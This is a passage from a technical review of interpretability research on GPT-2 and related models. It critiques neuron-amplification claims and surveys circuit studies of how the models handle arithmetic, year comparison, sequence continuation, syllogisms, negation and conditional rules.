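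The closest thing to a control is a result for GPT-2 Small from the first version, in which doubling every neuron in layer 1, without selecting particular neurons, gave an improvement of 15.3%. The best of 2,016 targeted settings achieved about the same improvement on hard mathematics in GPT-2 Medium. A gain of this size can therefore occur without selection, but the two results come from different models, so they do not show that selection is useless.

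A proper control would be easy to run. It would repeat the whole analysis on a version of the model where the supposed effect cannot exist, then compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. A similar search produces similar false findings in BERT, another language model, when its weights are random and it has learned nothing.

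For amplification, researchers could replace the selected neurons with random ones from the same layer, repeat the search over all 2,016 settings, and record the best gain. Repeating the entire search is essential, because the best of 2,016 random settings also benefits from luck. If $B$ random searches all do worse than the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 repetitions are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. They would take 20 times the original computing, but GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer. This would test the choice of neurons, but to test the choice of layer, the researchers would also have to check whether layer 8 comes first again on new sums.

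### Does amplifying arithmetic interfere with poetry?

Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether the specialised layers work independently. When they amplified 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by a factor of 2.5, just above the range of the main search, poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. When they amplified the poetry neurons in layer 21, arithmetic performance did not change meaningfully.

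The paper explains the result by the order of the layers. A change at layer 8 enters the residual stream and affects every later layer, including layer 21, but layer 8 has already run by the time a change occurs at layer 21. Changes in GPT-2 certainly do carry forward this way, but that is true of any change to any early layer. Changing fifteen random neurons in layer 8 might have hurt poetry just as much, and then the result would have nothing to do with arithmetic.

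The second half assumes that arithmetic is finished by layer 21. The model's design doesn't guarantee this, because a change at layer 21 can still alter the logits of the answer. In the first version's table, medium sums respond best at layer 22. The lack of any effect still counts slightly in favour of the map. It would be stronger evidence if Akhtar and colleagues had reported the size of the change and the number of sums.

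The drop in poetry is difficult to interpret because the paper does not define fluency. If fluency means the probability of the target token, the drop cannot come from the medium and hard tasks, because a probability of 0.066 cannot fall by 8 percentage points. The figure must come from easy poetry, a different score, or a mislabeled relative change.

The result also conflicts with the map, which treats layer 8 as specific to arithmetic because the same intervention has almost no effect on poetry or code. In the interference test, an intervention at layer 8 lowers poetry scores by 8 to 12 points. The two results cannot both describe the same intervention. The map may be referring to neurons chosen for poetry, or to gentler multipliers. The interference test counts against the idea that layer 8 matters for little besides arithmetic.

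### The sentiment test at layer 21

The most impressive numbers in the study come from a test on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews with labels for positive or negative sentiment. Akhtar and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium 200 of these, each followed by the word "Sentiment:", and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Both probabilities were tiny, so the old zones were no use. They measured confidence by the margin between the two:

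$$m = \frac{|P(\text{positive}) - P(\text{negative})|}{P(\text{positive}) + P(\text{negative})}$$

Before any intervention, GPT-2 Medium was right on 34.8% of the 66 reviews with a margin below 0.30 (the new Zone 1), 75.3% of the 89 between 0.30 and 0.60, and 84.4% of the 45 above 0.60 (the new Zone 3). It tended to choose the wrong answer on close calls, doing worse than a coin toss.

The usual method for choosing neurons failed here. When the researchers compared each kind of review with neutral text, 53% of the neurons for positive and negative sentiment were the same. They then compared positive reviews directly with negative ones and found, in layer 21, ten neurons for each sentiment with no overlap. Amplifying these had a dramatic effect on the uncertain reviews:

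| Multiplier | Accuracy in Zone 1 | Change from 34.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.4% | +1.5 points |
| 6 | 53.0% | +18.2 points |
| 10 | 83.3% | +48.5 points |
| 12 | 93.9% | +59.1 points |
| 13 | 92.4% | +57.6 points |

Accuracy in Zone 3 did not change at any setting. Akhtar and colleagues take this as confirmation that confident predictions come from saturated circuits, and that layer 21's role in abstract meaning extends to a new task.

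But the researchers used each review's true label to choose which neurons to amplify, turning up the positive neurons for a positive review and the negative ones for a negative review. The first version includes this detail, but the second leaves it out. Because the method needs the label, nobody could use it on a review whose sentiment they didn't already know, and the 93.9% doesn't measure how well GPT-2 can judge sentiment.

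A simple calculation shows how knowing the label could produce both results. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is zero when the model is undecided. A margin of $m$ corresponds to

$$|\ell| = \ln\frac{1+m}{1-m}$$

so every review in Zone 1 has $|\ell|$ below 0.62, and every review in Zone 3 has $|\ell|$ above 1.39. Suppose that amplification pushes $\ell$ by 1.0 towards the true label. Every wrong answer in Zone 1 becomes right, since none is more than 0.62 on the wrong side. No wrong answer in Zone 3 changes, since all are at least 1.39 on the wrong side. Right answers stay right everywhere, because the push is always in the correct direction. Accuracy would be 100% in Zone 1 and unchanged in Zone 3, and the model would not have had to read a single review. Saturated circuits are not needed to explain the pattern.

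The researchers tried five layers, and only layer 21 gave consistent gains in Zone 1. The others had no effect or made results worse, even with the help of the labels. Layer 21 therefore seems to contain neurons that can push the output towards "positive" or "negative" more reliably than those in the other four layers. However, it has only two layers above it, and its influence on the output doesn't show where GPT-2 works out a review's sentiment. A fairer test would amplify all twenty neurons for every review, so that the model's own activations determine which way the answer moves.

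Akhtar and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds. The gains in Zone 1 were 59.1, 63.6 and 49.2 points, which the first version summarises as 57.3 ± 7.4 points. The abstract of the second version gives the mean without the spread. The seeds select which 200 reviews go into the test, while the model is the same GPT-2 Medium each time. The repetitions therefore show that the effect does not depend on one sample of reviews. These results are not evidence about whether a model with the same design but a different training seed would also have its sentiment neurons in layer 21.

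### GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M

If layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium handles arithmetic because of how computation is divided among layers in such models, other models should have a counterpart. Akhtar and colleagues looked for one in two 12-layer models. The best layer for arithmetic was layer 1 in GPT-2 Small and layer 0, with 15 neurons and a multiplier of 3, in Pythia-160M, which belongs to a different model family.

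Pythia-160M improved by an average of 178.98%, the largest figure in the study, across five settings with baseline probabilities from 0.0002 to 0.0032. A gain of that size would raise a probability of 0.0032 to only about 0.009. Akhtar and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask readers to treat them as a reason for further work.

They suggest that the best layer is earlier in Pythia-160M because the model is shallower, and that the right depth for an intervention scales with the model's depth. The results do not fit the simplest form of this idea, in which the best layer is at the same relative depth in every model. Layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium is at a relative depth of 0.35, and the nearest equivalent in a 12-layer model is layer 4. The observed layers are at 0.09 in GPT-2 Small and 0 in Pythia-160M. Some other rule might connect the three models, but with only one best layer from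 each, almost any rule could be made to fit.

GPT-2 Medium's best layer is 8 for easy sums and 0 for hard sums. This suggests a different reading of the shift that Akhtar and colleagues attribute to a shallower model, since the same shift happens within one model when the sums get harder.

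## Where does GPT-2 process numbers?

GPT-2 is very bad at sums, which limits what anyone can learn about where it does them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", without worked examples. They ran the same prompts through GPT-NeoX-20B, a later model with about 13 times as many parameters. Each test had 500 prompts:

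| Task | GPT-2 XL | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 99 | 8% | 97% |
| Addition, numbers up to 520 | 0% | 79% |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 99 | 6% | 100% |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 520 | 0% | 95% |

GPT-2 Medium has less than a quarter of XL's parameters, so it probably does no better. Akhtar and colleagues measured tiny baseline probabilities for sums, which is consistent with this.

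Researchers cannot identify which layers a model needs for an ability it lacks, so most have either given GPT-2 easier tasks with numbers or trained it on addition before examining its internals.

### How GPT-2 Small compares two years

In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found a number task that GPT-2 Small does well. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 is valid. On 10,000 such sentences, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. Its probabilities drop again for endings 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because few such events in its training text lasted longer. The task therefore involves some knowledge of how long events last as well as a comparison of numbers.

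To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, changing the start year to one ending in 01 along one route at a time. In the order in which the model runs, the steps are:

1. At the position of "32", the MLPs of layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 (L0H1, L0H3 and L0H5) build up the vector that later heads copy from.
2. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1) attend from the last position to "32" and write that number into the residual stream there. Under the logit lens, the token these heads raise most is "32" itself.
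3. The MLP of layer 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowers performance by 14%, while patching its routes through the later MLPs lowers it by 39%.
4. The MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11 raise the years after 32. Layer 9 acts about equally through its direct route (28%) and through later MLPs (32%), and layer 10 mostly directly (56% against 16%). Layer 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start.

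The heads deliver a number, then, and the MLPs do the comparing. Within an MLP, the comparison takes many neurons. If $n_j(YY)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for start year $YY$, and $w_j$ is the vector it writes, its direct contribution to the logit of end year $y$ is

$$c_j(y, YY) = n_j(YY)\,\big(W_U[y] \cdot w_j\big)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every start year, so a neuron can scale its fixed pattern up or down but cannot move the cutoff from 32 to 33. In layer 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produce a rough cutoff in the right place, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

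Hanna and colleagues then tested the heads and late MLPs together. When they sent the real start year only through the circuit's routes and a year ending in 01 through everything else, the score fell only from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they did the reverse, the score dropped to −36.6%, so invalid years received more probability than valid ones. The score was probably negative because the circuit was still working, but on the wrong number. Given 1701, it should favour the years soon after 1701, which are too early to be valid for most of the start years in the test. A fuller version of the circuit that includes the parts in layers 0 to 3 scored 71.5%.

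This is good evidence that the circuit is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for completing these sentences, but it is not a general circuit for comparing numbers. With the same circuit, the model recovers 88.9% of its performance on price ranges ("ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17"). But after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the circuit still makes later years more likely, although a war can't start after it ends. After "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorised answers and real mathematical ability.

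They also found that some information can be read from the model but matters less than it seems to. The vectors that enter the late MLPs lie in order of start year, like the hours on a clock. Removing the dimensions that show this order changed the model's performance very little, though a comparison would seem to need that order. The model still scored 64.7% after they removed all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs.

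### What later studies changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm this circuit but disagree about how many parts it needs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for the circuit automatically, treating each token position separately. The circuit it finds has far fewer connections than one found by an automatic method that ignores position, but preserves a similar share of the behaviour. This makes sense because the heads must attend to one particular token in this task.

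In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked the connections without patching, by tracing credit for the answer backwards through a single run of the model. The routes they recovered match the published circuit. Credit in the earliest layers needs caution, because on another task in GPT-2 Small, parts of layer 0 received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. An early head or MLP can therefore matter for prompts about years because it matters for nearly all text.

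*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks the MLPs of GPT-2 Small into 9,208 units and ranks them by importance for the greater-than task. GPT-5.5 labelled the top units based on the ordinary text that activates them. At least two of the top three units in layer 10 respond to numbers and years, as in "published in 1758". The top three in layer 6 respond to measurements, punctuation and a mixture of words. These results fit a circuit whose late MLPs do the comparing, and they also show that a unit can contribute to a number task without being mainly about numbers.

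The circuit seems to survive in a model half as deep. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2 Small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to reproduce its predictions. DistilGPT-2 gives valid years a total probability of 0.750, which is 87.7% of GPT-2 Small's 0.855. The largest direct contributions come from layer 9 in GPT-2 Small and layer 4 in DistilGPT-2, which are at almost the same relative depth (0.82 and 0.80). The attention pattern of L4H1 in DistilGPT-2 closely matches that of L9H1 in GPT-2 Small, with a mean correlation of 0.945.

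Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping, but a simpler explanation is that L4H1 may have started as a copy of L9H1. DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 Small, and the two heads have the same head number. If so, training only had to preserve the head. They also did not patch L4H1 to test whether the model needs it. Similar attention is weak evidence of similar function. In their own results for another circuit, some heads had well-matched attention patterns but did not do the same job. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), attention to the start year identifies candidate heads in three newer models that all solve the task, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the models use those heads.

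### How GPT-2 Small continues a sequence

GPT-2 Small can also count. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) used prompts that pair names with rising numbers. One ends with "Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", and the answer is 6. They made matching prompts with number words and months, 1,536 of each kind, and kept only templates on which the model clearly preferred the right answer.

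The score was the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt, here the logit of 6 minus the logit of 5. The components that stand out on this score must therefore help to find the 5 or turn it into 6.

In the resulting circuit, L1H5 links items of the same type, such as two months, while L4H4 links them only when they are in order. L7H11 then brings information about the sequence to the last position, where L9H1 attends strongly to the most recent item. The layer 9 MLP is mainly responsible for producing the next item.

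With the logit lens, the top prediction for "8 9 10 11" is "11" after layers 7 and 8, and "12" after layer 9. The same switch from the last item to the next happens at layer 9 in 1,531 of the 1,536 prompts with other words between the numerals. It also happens there in 91% of prompts with number words and 97% of prompts with months.

Ablation supports this interpretation for layer 9's MLP. Removing it from the full model lowers the score for numerals by 71%, more than removing any other MLP. Removing layer 0's MLP causes the second-largest drop, 63%, but Lan and colleagues suspect that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, which would make it important for most text.

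Removing L9H1 lowers the score for numerals by 35% when only the circuit is left running, but by only 9% in the full model. Other components can apparently make up for its loss, so an ablation in the full model would make this head look almost irrelevant for numerals. Removing it from the full model lowers the score for months much more, by 44%.

L9H1 is also part of the greater-than circuit. When Lan and colleagues passed the number 78 through the head's output matrix, the tokens it raised most were 79, 80 and 81. A head that favours slightly larger numbers would help with both tasks. This could be why L9H1 was the only head with a strong direct effect on the years in Hanna and colleagues' experiments.

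Counting and adding may also share parts, but the evidence comes from a larger model. GPT-2 Small fails at most arithmetic prompts, so Lan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, which has heads similar to L4H4 and L9H1. When they removed the 80 to 90 heads in each of its sequence circuits, the model failed 98% to 100% of the two-digit additions it had previously got right, compared with 33% after they removed 100 random heads. The random sets left out the heads that all three sequence circuits share, so some of the gap could come from a few heads that Llama needs for many tasks.

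### How GPT-2 XL adds after extra training

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, took the other approach and trained GPT-2 XL to add. They used every pair of numbers from 0 to 260, each worded as a question in one of five ways, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. The model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly. These pairs were not in the training set and would be hard to answer from memory, so the model had probably learned some method of adding.

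Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer. Their main example is "Put together 15 and 93", with the answer 108. Across the test sums, predictions between layers 20 and 30 are usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and the exact answer appears in later layers.

To see how the later layers correct the answer, Zhou and colleagues looked at the logits of the number tokens from 0 to 520 as a curve. Any such curve is a sum of waves, which a Fourier transform separates:

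$$z_t \approx \sum_{T} A_T \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(t - c_T)}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is a candidate answer, $T$ is the period of a wave, $A_T$ is its strength and $c_T$ is the position of a peak. A wave with a period of 2 that peaks at 108 also peaks at all other even numbers, so it represents the answer's remainder after division by 2 (the answer modulo 2). Waves with periods of 5 and 10 likewise represent the remainders after division by 5 and 10. These short waves, and one with a period of 2.5, were unusually strong in the model's late layers.

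A small calculation shows how the waves combine. Suppose that three of them have equal strength and all peak at 108:

| Candidate answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 109 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 113 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The short waves easily separate 108 from 109 and 110, but they cannot separate 108 from 118, which also ends in 8. Separating those two takes long waves, which are high around 108 and lower further away. The long waves only need to be roughly right, because the short waves determine the last digit.

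In the worked example, the MLP of layer 33 favours even numbers and the MLP of layer 45 favours numbers that end in 8. The attention output of layer 40 has strong waves with periods of 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention blocks or both. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
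|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model makes errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still gets the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors are smaller than 6. The MLPs therefore mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies the remainders. The MLPs must also supply some of the remainders, as layer 33 does in the example, because accuracy is much lower when both lose their short waves than when only attention does.

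These interventions filtered every layer at once, so they are strong evidence about the roles of MLPs and attention, but not about individual layers. The evidence for the roles of layers 33, 40 and 45 comes from reading their outputs. No one removed the short waves from just one of these layers to see whether the answer changed.

Part of the mechanism is in place before layer 0, in the embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 XL represents numbers with waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, these waves did not appear and accuracy reached only 94.44%, with many answers off by one. GPT-2 Small trained from scratch reached 53.95%. When GPT-2 Small started with the original number embeddings and all other weights randomly initialized, it reached 100% in all five training runs. Training on web text therefore gave GPT-2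 a useful representation of numbers, even though the model never learned to add reliably with it.

Newer studies suggest that the waves are common in models that can add, though their location varies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours using just 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. These neurons use periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a single "arithmetic layer", but Llama-3.1-8B is much more capable than GPT-2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for separate neurons for each digit position in other recent models, searching only the MLPs after the numbers being added had reached the last token position.

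*SCIT* (2026) studies two 12-layer models based on GPT-2 that had extra training in arithmetic. They carry out intermediate steps in hidden vectors rather than in words. The researchers replaced the value vectors, which attention heads copy from earlier positions, with those from another problem. In layers 8 and 9, at the final step, this made the first model favour the other problem's answer 88% to 91% of the time, and the second model 96% to 99%. In layers 10 and 11, the figures were 2% to 3% for the first model and 13% to 19% for the second. Information from heads in layers 10 and 11 may arrive too late, because at most two MLPs remain to use it.

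### Following a sum through an unmodified model

Extra training may have changed where GPT-2 XL processes sums, so looking at the original model is useful too. Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens after each attention block and each MLP, first in GPT-NeoX-20B, which can add, and then in GPT-2 XL. They number GPT-NeoX-20B's layers from 1 to 44.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, numbers become noticeably more probable as predictions from about layer 9, long before they are related to the answer. The top prediction after an attention block is often one of the two numbers in the sum, typically around layer 21, but this never happens after an MLP. The correct answer begins to emerge around layers 35 to 40 for large sums, and can appear as early as layer 26 for small ones. Attention seems to bring in the two numbers, and the MLPs seem to combine them.

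An intervention supports the first half of this account. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from a prompt that had a different number or a minus sign, and the main effects were in layers 12 to 19. Inserting the minus version at layer 14 alone cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. They did not run a matching test on the MLPs, so the evidence that MLPs combine the numbers comes from the lens.

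In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers was ever the top prediction. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats this number as the input to a function and represents the other less explicitly. The second number may also have been present in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, numbers are probable predictions from the first layer, too early for the model to have identified the task. The numbers in the prompt reach the last position, but they appear after both MLPs and attention, with no clear division of work between the two. In the middle and late layers, the model's best numerical guess gets closer to the right size, then moves away again near the end. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar approach to the right size in the fine-tuned model, where the late layers then found the exact answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have built on something already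 there, but the two experiments used different prompts and no one has compared the models directly.

### Relative depths

The studies use different methods, so the depths in the table are only roughly comparable. "Recognising" includes preparing a number's vector for later use. "Moving" means carrying information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

| Model and task | Recognising numbers | Moving them | Producing the answer |
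|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, comparing years | 0–0.27 | 0.45–0.82 | 0.73–1 |
| GPT-2 Small, continuing sequences | 0.09–0.36 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.82 |
| DistilGPT-2, comparing years | 0–0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80–1 |
| GPT-2 XL, addition after extra training | In the embeddings | Not measured | Roughly at 0.43–0.64, exactly at about 0.70–0.96 |
| GPT-2 XL, addition without extra training | From 0 | Happens, depth unclear | Fails |
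| GPT-NeoX-20B, addition | From 0.19 | 0.26–0.47 | 0.58–1 |

Layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium is at a depth of 0.35, shallower than every depth in the last column. If amplifying this layer helps with sums, the amplification more likely strengthens information about the numbers than produces the answer.

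## Where does GPT-2 process negation, conditionals and syllogisms?

"Logic" is a looser label than "arithmetic". Akhtar and colleagues, who assigned logic to layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, tested a syllogism about Socrates. In *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, Saraipour and Zhang (2025) use "syllogism" for prompts that read "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is". Other researchers have studied how GPT-2 handles "not", "if" and "all", or "because".

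In all these tasks, a model can get the right answer without using logic, because some words tend to follow others. A layer that matters for the task may therefore be tracking either the form of the argument or familiar wording, and researchers can tell which only by using a well-chosen control.

### Syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." The shared term, B, is called the middle term and does not appear in the conclusion. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 everything except the final letter and scored it by the logit of C minus the logit of B. A positive score counts as correct, so guessing between the two letters would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-2 Small did badly. GPT-2 Medium's average accuracy over three sets of prompts, one with letters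 and two with real words, was more than five times as high, so Kim and colleagues looked for the circuit there. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, accuracy fell with letters but rose with words.

They used two kinds of contrasting prompt. In one, they replaced the second B with a new letter ("All A are B. All D are C."), which breaks the chain between the premises. Components that respond to this change must depend on the match between the two Bs. In the other, they changed all the letters, to trace how each one reaches the end of the prompt. The circuit they found in GPT-2 Medium works roughly like this:

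1. At the second B, four heads in layers 5 to 7 (L5H8, L6H1, L6H15 and L7H2) attend to the token just after the first B. They are induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. They register that B has occurred before.
2. At the position of C, L11H10 attends to the second B more than to any other token and writes a vector that lowers B's logit. Kim and colleagues checked this with a version of the logit lens for all 26 letters, and the head lowers whichever letter it attends to.
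3. At the end of the prompt, L9H9, L11H1 and L12H1 push towards the wrong answer. The prompt ends in "A are", the first premise has "A are B", and these heads copy the B.
4. L14H14, L15H14 and L18H12 then bring information from the position of C to the end, and L19H1 suppresses B once more. The balance shifts from B to C, although L17H2 and L23H10 still work against it.

The circuit thus corrects a tendency to repeat the first premise. Mean-ablating these heads lowered the score, and keeping only these heads restored the full model's performance. The same was true when Kim and colleagues used numbers instead of letters, or "Each ... is" instead of "All ... are". None of the heads is in layer 10. This does not contradict Akhtar and colleagues, who amplified MLP neurons, because this circuit consists only of attention heads.

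Letters have no meaning, so GPT-2 Medium cannot be remembering facts about them. It could still be following the order of the words and not the logic. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms stand for, and their results allow a direct check. "Some A are B" means the same as "Some B are A", and "No A are B" means the same as "No B are A". Four pairs of forms differ only in which way round the first premise is:

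| First premise runs from A to B | Accuracy | First premise runs from B to A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some A are B. All B are C. | 43% | Some B are A. All B are C. | 84% |
| Some A are B. No B are C. | 18% | Some B are A. No B are C. | 53% |
| Some A are B. No C are B. | 9% | Some B are A. No C are B. | 53% |
| No A are B. All C are B. | 4% | No B are A. All C are B. | 24% |

Reversing the premise doesn't change the logic, but accuracy is 20 to 44 points higher each time. Based on the circuit, this may be because when the premise is "B are A", the prompt no longer contains the string "A are B", so the heads in step 3 have nothing to copy. The order of terms in the second premise can matter as much. The model scores 59% on "All A are B. No B are C." but 8% on "All A are B. No C are B.", which means the same.

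Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model scores at least 60%, but only four forms meet that threshold, including the original at 67%. GPT-2 Medium therefore has a mechanism that works for any letters, but only in some word orders. A further control would be an invalid argument with a repeated term, such as "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are". If L11H10 suppresses B there too, it responds to repetition rather than validity. The study can't distinguish the two because all 15 of its forms are valid.

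When a syllogism uses real words, the model's knowledge can conflict with the argument. Kim and colleagues built one set of syllogisms from true premises and another from false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both sets. Running it alone restored the model's performance only on the first set, so other heads must contribute when the premises are false.

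They also changed the subject of the argument, such as "pilots". This should make no difference, since C follows and B does not, whatever A is. With letters, the logit difference barely changed on average (a drop of 0.00, standard deviation 0.64). With words, it fell by an average of 0.66, but the results varied a lot between prompts (standard deviation 1.27). The choice between "people" and "blond" therefore depends partly on what the sentence is about. Much newer models have the same weakness. Most of those in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) did better when logic agreed with intuition.

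### Negation

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, place negation in the middle of GPT-2 Small, at layers 4 to 6. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "not", "never" or "cannot", and compared the probability of the same target token $t$ after each version:

$$\text{NES} = \ln P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \ln P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

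Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive Negation Effect Score (NES) as a failure, because it means the model favours the affirmative sentence. By this standard, GPT-2 Small fails on 100% of sentences about capitals, 60% of sentences about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") and 25% of sentences about who drives what.

The standard is puzzling because a model that takes account of "not" should give "France" less probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than it would without the "not", which should make its score positive. If the targets are mostly words of this kind, the 100% failure rate for capitals is closer to a 100% success rate. For a sentence about what an invented person likes, neither a positive nor a negative score is clearly right. The average score also ranges from −2.26 to 3.76 depending on the template, so it must reflect much besides negation.

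To find the layers, the researchers ran the model on the negated sentence and replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative sentence. The effect on the score peaked around layers 4 and 5, and the strongest heads were L5H11 and L4H4. L4H4 is also one of the heads GPT-2 Small uses to continue sequences of numbers and months. The search used 938 pairs about abilities, and later tests used 402 other pairs.

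On the new pairs, ablating the top heads raised the score for all five forms of negation, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. Al Mofael and colleagues plot these effects but do not give numerical values. They then ran what they call a rescue. A rescue normally restores what the ablation removed, to test whether the original behaviour returns. Here they instead inserted the heads' outputs from the *affirmative* sentence, and the score rose further.

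They take this as proof that the heads carry an affirmative signal. But the interventions change only the negated run, so a higher score means that the target became less probable after "cannot". If the heads carried an affirmative signal, inserting it should have made the negated prediction more like the affirmative one. The score, which averaged 0.96 for sentences about abilities, should then have moved towards zero, but it rose. The control with random heads is good evidence that these particular heads affect the prediction, but what they contribute remains unclear.

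The result is also much weaker on ordinary text. On xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, ablating eight of the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative outputs instead raised it to 0.764. The drop of 0.007 corresponds to a 0.7% change in the ratio of the two probabilities and is in the opposite direction from the main experiment. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads favour affirmative statements in simple templates and detect words like "not" in richer text. With effects this small, it is at least as likely that the heads do very little on xNot360.

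A better measure would compare two candidate answers, one right with "not" and one right without it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for larger models, with prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, but adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. So the model responds to the word, but often too weakly to change its answer. This is partly because attention in later layers promotes words that go with "amphibian", such as "frog". When the researchers stopped that attention from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8%. The attention that handles "not" correctly is around layer 14, a little below the middle of the model.

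That fits a location in the middle of GPT-2, but another study of GPT-2 Small points to the last layer, layer 11. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) swapped activations between sentences with and without negation, such as "nice" and "not nice", and found the largest effect on sentiment at that layer.

The gap may come partly from the tasks, since one is predicting the next word and the other is judging whether a sentence is praise, but the measures probably explain more of it. Hatua scored sentiment with a probe on the final layer, so a patch at layer 11 changes the probe's input directly, and no later layer can dilute it. Thirteen of the 15 kinds of context in the study, including sarcasm, had nearly the same three top layers (9, 10 and 11), which fits with the peak coming largely from the probe's position. Scoring the same sentences with both measures would separate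 the two explanations.

### "If" and "all"

GPT-2 Small cannot answer questions about explicit rules without extra training. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RuleTaker, a collection of short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which can be answered true, false or unknown. GPT-2 Small was right 27% of the time, no better than guessing, and 96% of the time after training on the task. The paper's layer results therefore describe a retrained model. The models in *A Implies B* (2024) differ even more from the original GPT-2, since they are small GPT-2-like models trained only on a logic problem.

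Chauhan and colleagues tested "if" by swapping the end of one rule for the end of another. For example, one prompt contains "If Dave is nice then he is happy" and another contains "If Ram is cool then he is great". After one chosen layer, they replaced the residual stream at "happy" with the one at "great", and asked "Is Dave great?" The swap worked if the model answered as though the rule about Dave ended in "great".

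In the retrained GPT-2 Small, changing the representation of "happy" worked about 50% of the time in the first layer but only about 5% of the time from layer 6 onward. By then, attention heads have presumably copied the relevant information to other positions, so changing the original has little effect. The two other models had a similar but smaller drop. The success rate started at around 30% in a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and fell by layer 4, and it started at around 25% in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and fell by layer 7.

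In another experiment, the researchers set every token's activation to zero except those of the full stops and question mark. GPT-2 Small still answered accurately as long as they did this in layers 7 to 11, so by then the punctuation already holds the information the model uses from the rule. DeepSeek and Gemma depend on punctuation much less.

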